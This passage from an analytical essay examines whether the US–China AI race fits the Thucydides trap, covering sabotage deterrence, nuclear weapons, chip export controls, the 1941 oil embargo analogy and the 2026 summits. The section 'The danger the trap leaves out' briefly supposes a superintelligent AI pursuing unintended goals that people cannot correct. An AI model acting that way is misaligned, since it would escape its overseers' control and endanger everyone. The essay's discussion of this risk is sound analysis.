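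The argument is a good answer to people who hold both assumptions. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that it applies less if superintelligence arrives gradually, since rivals could then keep pace.

### Sabotage in place of war

To stop an American AI project, China might only have to damage some data centres or corrupt a training run, the long computation that produces a model. That would be easier than defeating the United States.

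Hendrycks and colleagues build their strategy on this possibility. They mention the Thucydides trap in only one sentence, as a name for the alarm that a rising state provokes, and their argument works whichever country is ahead. In what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that makes a bid for dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by covert cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres. This threat deters every state from trying. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, but that keeping it stable would require measures such as agreeing on which responses count as escalation and placing data centres far from cities.

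The two-period example shows why sabotage might appeal to the declining state. When its chances were about to fall from 0.8 to 0.3, no bargain could prevent war. If sabotage limited the fall to 0.6, a bargain could again prevent war, provided that the sabotage reduced the declining state's payoff by no more than 0.2. Formal work supports this in principle. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) cites a result by Schram that low-level conflict can resolve the commitment problem by slowing the shift in power.

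But the option of sabotage also makes some kind of attack more likely, because governments that would never start a war might still approve a cyberattack. Whether the conflict then escalates depends on how the victim responds. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop an AI programme, and if the cyberattacks failed, the next step would be to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country. A saboteur also has to act at the right time, which is difficult when nobody outside the project can tell how far it has got.

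### Would nuclear weapons keep the peace?

Nuclear weapons are the best reason to doubt that either country would deliberately start a war over AI. A fearful government would have to attack while its rival's arsenal still worked, so its immediate losses would be enormous however large the coming shift in power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. In support, they cite a 2025 working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, a US research organisation.

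Fearon doubts that AI would remove nuclear deterrence later, either. His 2025 RAND essay, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", as summarised by Rendall and colleagues, argues that countermeasures could protect submarines and mobile launchers and defeat a missile shield, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures. He and other sceptics also point out that brilliant designs still have to be procured and produced. If he is right, *p*₂ never comes near zero and the shift in power takes years.

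These are strong objections to the idea of a decisive advantage, but governments act on what they believe. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make leaders quick to attack in a crisis. They also point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Katzke and Futerman add that a government might choose a limited strike in the hope that the other side would not answer with nuclear weapons. A limited strike seems a likelier route to disaster than an all-out attack, which makes no sense in the model if the expected damage is high enough. A limited strike can look worth the risk until the other side retaliates.

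Disbelief may also preserve peace for a time, since leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction have no reason to fight over it. But they could change their minds abruptly. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly, and a government that had dismissed the danger until then would have little time to negotiate.

Spying and copying also weaken the case for war, because they make the shift in power smaller. Even the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb, leaked important information to the Soviet Union. If China can steal or reproduce each American advance within months, it has little reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that this leaves the United States with a dilemma. With poor security, it would gain no lasting lead from the race, but excellent security would take away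 China's peaceful way of keeping up. Strict security would also tend to concentrate the work in a few places, making it easier to destroy.

### Does AI take the rivalry beyond the trap?

Cai agrees that AI makes shifts in power faster and harder to measure, but concludes that the rivalry no longer fits Allison's pattern. Cai proposes the term "symbiotic rivalry" for competition between countries that depend on the same supply chains, face the same dangers and share a community of researchers. No country makes every part of an advanced AI system. Deepfakes, automated cyberattacks and runaway AI would threaten both countries, which is why both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. Advances spread across borders through open-source software and models, so no government can easily keep them to itself.

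In the model, economic dependence makes war more damaging and open research makes the shift in power smaller, so both favour peace. But neither guarantees it, since Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners. Cai also observes that American export controls push China to develop its own technology faster, which makes Americans more anxious, and recommends that China rely less on foreign chips. That advice is understandable for a country under export controls, but following it would weaken the economic ties on which the argument relies.

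The article is more persuasive against the view that war is inevitable, which Allison also rejects, than against his claim that war is likely. It identifies forces that make war more likely and forces that make it less likely, but doesn't show which are stronger.

### The danger the trap leaves out

In Allison's account, the worst outcome is a war between two states. With superintelligence, both states could avoid war and still lose control of the AI. Rendall and colleagues regard this as potentially the worst of the three risks they describe, the other two being war and losing the race. Developers may give an AI system the wrong goals, or it may learn goals they did not intend. A system capable of overpowering any army would be very hard to correct.

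The race makes this more likely. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would probably have to improve extremely fast to give one state a decisive advantage, and rapid improvement leaves the least time to develop ways to control it. Competition also draws money and researchers away from that work.

A government might accept the danger anyway. In one of their examples, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. If inspections reduced the chance of China building it to below 10 percent, they would decide not to.

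Katzke and Futerman therefore see the race as a problem of trust. They give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two numbers, which contradicts their definition.) With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same. This result depends on states valuing mutual restraint above winning alone. A government confident that it could control its own superintelligence might reverse that order, and racing would then be its best choice even if it fully trusted its rival to hold back.

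Fearon is sceptical of the danger and asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They also see an opening for cooperation, since neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI. The United States shared information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that governments could share methods of controlling AI for the same reason.

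## How the trap is used in disputes over chip controls and in US–China talks

Supporters and critics of US chip controls can both appeal to the trap. The controls restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, the machines that make them, and computing power based on them. Supporters want to stop China from catching up, while critics see a ruling power acting out of fear. Xi Jinping, China's president, has used Allison's phrase in talks with two American presidents.

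### The controls so far

The first chip controls came in October 2022 and covered American chip-making equipment anywhere in the world. According to Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), US officials wanted to cut China off from the chips behind its military modernisation, surveillance systems and broader economy. The Biden administration expanded the rules in 2023 and 2024. In January 2025 it added the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips.

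The Trump administration loosened this policy. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2026 it began to judge applications to sell China two powerful chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The conditions in the Federal Register include a laboratory check of every shipment and a list of remote users from China and several other countries.

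Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries without importing them. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Based on Nvidia's published specifications, the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s, a small fraction of what a leading AI lab uses. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Congress was considering stricter controls as part of its annual defence bill in early December, The Washington Sun reported that month.

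There is some evidence that the controls are limiting Chinese AI labs. Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese lab, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI missed its planned November release of a new flagship model. The rent for one of Nvidia's best chips fell 7 percent in the weeks around the new rule, while Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

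But chips only partly explain Z.AI's delay. One of the sources also put part of the blame on American companies getting better at preventing distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Z.AI also released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size. If that is right, Chinese labs can make up for some of the missing chips with better design. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag behind competitors at up to nine months, which would not give those competitors a permanent lead.

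### Do controls postpone the danger or create it?

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. He did not need Thucydides to make this case, but it can be restated as an argument about the trap:

1. The most capable AI requires very large numbers of advanced chips.
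2. The United States and its allies control the supply, and China will need years to replace it.
3. Controls therefore slow China down and postpone the point at which it draws level.
4. War is most likely around that point, so postponing it makes war less likely in the meantime.

The reports about Moonshot support the third step, though Z.AI's smaller model counts against it. The fourth step is a claim about parity that comes from Organski, not Allison. Even if Organski is right, a delay helps only if the two governments use it to make the later shift less dangerous.

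Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, offers a different reason to restrict technology, which is to deter China from conflict. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Pottinger (2023) considers limits on chip-making machines and design software that would prolong China's reliance on imported chips. China would then have more to lose from a conflict with its suppliers. He acknowledges that the limits could also be costly for the United States.

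The opposing argument starts from the suspicion that Allison attributes to rising powers:

1. China's leaders already believe that the United States wants to hold their country down.
2. The controls restrict a technology with many civilian uses, which makes it hard to present them as a narrow military precaution.
3. Chinese leaders therefore take them as proof of containment, and expect to fall further behind in AI.
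4. A government that expects to be weaker later has a reason to act sooner, and Taiwan is the likeliest place.

In June 2020, the first Trump administration was trying to cut the Chinese telecoms company Huawei off from advanced chips. That month, in a National Interest article titled *Could Donald Trump’s War Against Huawei Trigger a Real War With China?*, Allison raised the possibility that Beijing might "make Taiwan the solution to its advanced semiconductor problem". Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had told the company's leaders that it had "entered a state of war".

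People can support the controls while accepting that they raise the risk of war. *Biden’s justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer*, a 2022 Washington Examiner column, takes this position in its title. The slower spiral of controls and Chinese self-reliance that Cai describes would not require an attack on Taiwan.

The weakest step is the claim that Chinese leaders expect to fall behind. Michael McFaul, a Stanford political scientist and former US ambassador to Russia, visited Beijing shortly after the May 2026 summit. In *Beijing Trip Report*, he writes that many of the professors and analysts he met saw China as rising and the United States as declining, though some of China's best specialists on America disagreed. A government that expects its relative position to improve has no reason to fear that its chance to act is running out. Chinese leaders could still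 have that fear about AI, where a temporary lead might matter more than long-run economic growth, but the argument needs evidence that they do.

The trap may also add nothing to the case for or against controls. If Allison is right, slowing China's rise should reduce the danger of war, and making the United States more fearful should increase it. Controls may do both, and his account offers no way to tell which effect is larger. MacLean (2026), in *Why Xi Invoked the Thucydides Trap*, comes close to this position when he calls the risk of war from confrontation an "elementary" commonplace, though he is writing about the trap in general, not chips. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, an issue brief from ICLE, a law and economics research centre, treats the dispute over controls as one about timelines and predictions.

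This seems right about Allison's count of wars. How soon AI will bring a military advantage, and how soon China can make its own chips, are better guides to policy than what happened in 1870. The commitment problem is more useful than the count because it helps explain why it matters how suddenly a policy changes what the other side expects. An abrupt cut-off that looks permanent is more dangerous in this respect than a gradual restriction that China could negotiate away.

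### The 1941 oil embargo

Several writers have compared the controls to the American oil embargo that preceded Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Ray Dalio, founder of the investment firm Bridgewater, said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023) that "Chips is like oil back then". Bloomberg Opinion's *Japan’s Path to World War II Shows Risks of Trump’s Huawei Ban* made a similar comparison in 2019. Allison's work provides a basis for the comparison, since his cases include Japan's war with the United States, and in his Huawei article he asks whether a country cut off from an essential import might go to war to get it.

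Like China now, Japan before Pearl Harbor wanted to stop depending on a rival's exports, and American officials thought this aim incompatible with the international order they favoured. The historian Michael Barnhart discusses this and other parallels, including American officials' fights over how to apply export controls and financial sanctions, in ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*.

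According to the South China Morning Post's *Beware a new generation of ‘Washington Warriors’ bent on deterring China*, President Franklin Roosevelt meant to let Japan buy enough oil for its existing operations but not enough to extend the war beyond China. He froze Japan's assets in late July 1941 and left officials to decide how much oil it could buy. They released no money for oil, so the restriction became a total embargo. Chip controls could also turn out stricter than policymakers intend. For example, a data centre operator that is unsure how to count its linked sites towards the new threshold may drop all its Chinese customers.

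The comparison fits less well on timing. An officer quoted in *The "Blood and Nukes for Oil" Wars*, a chapter of the book *The Coming China Wars*, put Japan's oil reserves in September 1941 at 50 million barrels and its navy's consumption at 2,900 barrels an hour. At that rate the navy alone would have used up the reserves in about two years, so Japan's leaders knew roughly when their ships would run out of fuel.

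Oil is used up when burned, but China can keep using the chips it already owns for years, and its factories can make more, though less advanced ones. China would fall behind a rival with better chips, but its armed forces would keep operating. The remote-access rule makes the comparison with oil somewhat closer, because a data centre can cut off rented computing power immediately. Under the 90-day limit, some Chinese labs could lose capacity by mid-February 2027.

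Nuclear weapons are a larger difference. Japan's leaders hoped that early victories would persuade the United States to accept a limited defeat. They were wrong, but in December 1941 neither country could destroy the other's cities within an hour. Chinese leaders planning an attack on American forces would have to consider the possibility of such destruction from the first day.

Japan could also seize the oil it lacked. It captured the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies in 1942 and soon had many of the damaged wells producing again. Taiwan makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, largely in TSMC's factories, but an invader could not run those factories without constant supplies of materials, spare parts and software from abroad. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable. The Netherlands and Japan supply much of the equipment and would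 be unlikely to help an invader. Both announced chip controls of their own in March 2023, as CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* notes.

So taking Taiwan would not solve China's chip problem, but it could create the same problem for the United States, which relies on Taiwanese factories for most of its AI chips. The stricter the controls, the less China would lose if those factories stopped. This is an argument for Pottinger's idea of restricting chip-making tools while letting China keep buying some chips, which would give China more reason to want the factories undamaged. But those chips would also help China catch up, which is what the controls are supposed to prevent.

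### Xi's use of the phrase

Xi has used the phrase since at least 2014, according to MacLean. In a speech in Seattle in September 2015, the month Allison's Atlantic essay appeared, he said there was "no such thing as the so-called Thucydides trap", but that major countries might create such traps for themselves through repeated miscalculation. *Thucydides Returns*, on the blog globalrealist, recounts that Xi raised it with President Biden in Lima in November 2024. On both occasions he denied that war was inevitable.

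At the Beijing summit on 14 May 2026, Xi asked Trump whether their countries could "overcome the Thucydides Trap and create a new paradigm of major-country relations". According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he proposed "constructive strategic stability", meaning mostly cooperation, with competition kept within limits. Xi also warned that the two governments would have "clashes and even conflicts" if they mishandled Taiwan.

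Trump did not address the question. In the transcript published by Senate Democrats, *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Xi Jinping of China in Beijing* (2026), he praised Xi and the children at the welcome ceremony and promised a better relationship than ever. The next day he posted that Xi had "very elegantly" said the United States was perhaps a declining nation. Salon (2026) points out that this did not resemble anything Xi had said in public. According to Krugman's *A Tale of Thucydides*, Trump explained that Xi meant the country's decline under Biden.

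Xi returned to the subject at the White House on 24 September. He said that competition should be "a race of catching up with one another" and that the two militaries should improve their crisis communication. He then added, "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome" (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026).

Commentators sympathetic to Beijing interpret these remarks as an appeal for accommodation. Warwick Powell, an Australian academic writing in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, argues in *Transcending the Thucydides Trap in Beijing* (2026) that Xi's question was an invitation, not a taunt. He thinks "constructive strategic stability" offers the United States a dignified way to adjust to a world with several centres of power. Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, takes the September remark to mean that each country should make room for the other's ambitions.

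In a post quoted in Hilden's *Trump labeled 'weird' as Xi delivers blunt warning right to his face*, McFaul wrote on the day of the White House ceremony that Xi invokes the trap to mean that China is rising and the United States is declining. McFaul found it odd that an American president would let this go unchallenged in the White House.

The two readings are compatible. Asking a ruling power to adjust makes little sense unless its position has weakened, at least relative to the other country. But Allison's definition does not imply absolute decline. Britain was growing richer in 1913, though more slowly than Germany. McFaul's stronger reading therefore relies on what people in Beijing believe, not on the phrase itself, and his own visit provides some evidence of those beliefs.

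The more important question is what each side is expected to change. Allison expects painful adjustments from both. Wortzel (2026) thinks Chinese leaders made clear in May that the United States should be the one to make way. MacLean calls Xi's question a threat, and points out that the official account of the meeting contains no offer by Xi to change China's own behaviour. He also accuses Allison of neglecting the risks of accommodation, which in his view include a world order dominated by a repressive government.

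MacLean is right that the Chinese account lists no concession by China comparable to the request that the United States "exercise extra caution" over Taiwan. The scholars McFaul met in Beijing thought Xi had got what he wanted on Taiwan, and Trump later delayed arms shipments to the island. But Xi's offer of crisis communication between the two militaries would also protect the United States, and it addresses the danger Allison emphasises most, an incident neither government wants.

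Some Chinese writers think Americans take the trap too seriously. Li Xing, a professor at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, argues in a September 2026 commentary that recent American governments of both parties have tended to see China in terms of the trap and so have centred their foreign policy on rivalry. Trump's response in May fits this description poorly, since he first ignored the phrase and then took it as a comment on his predecessor.

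### What the 2026 talks produced on AI

The Chinese account of the May talks lists trade, health, agriculture, tourism and law enforcement as areas for more cooperation, but not AI. McFaul reports that the two governments issued no joint statement.

At the September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, an Axios report from that month. Trump's officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general, as the Bureau of Industry and Security does in its announcement about chips, so the dialogue's name does not limit the talks to systems far beyond human ability. In his White House speech, Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control". Wang judges that the summit produced no direct breakthrough on AI.

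Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China's account repeated the words about human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

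The written record therefore contains much less than the leaders' descriptions of it suggest. It includes a place to talk, a way to report incidents and a general principle, but no limit on what either country may build. An agreement like the one Bessent described would go further than Biden and Xi did in Lima in 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But governments can interpret "involved" in many ways, and neither side has explained how the other could check its compliance.

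The talks did not stop the United States from tightening its chip controls. It announced the remote-access rule on 15 November, just before Trump left for Asia, and Xi still met him. This is weak evidence against the idea that each new restriction pushes China closer to a break, though a few weeks is too short a time to tell.

Henry Kissinger and Allison had proposed a more ambitious plan in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, published in Foreign Affairs in October 2023. They wanted the American and Chinese presidents to discuss the dangers of AI in person, with advice from experts in both countries. They suggested that an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities might eventually follow. They drew on Cold War arms control but recognised that AI would be harder to control because private companies develop it and software is easier to copy and hide than missiles.

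The 2026 talks have achieved the first part of this proposal, and the new dialogue may have begun the second, but nothing resembling inspection exists yet. The chip controls have produced some of the records inspectors would need, such as laboratory checks of shipments and lists of remote users, but China has no access to comparable information about American data centres. An arms control agreement would have to let each government check on the other.
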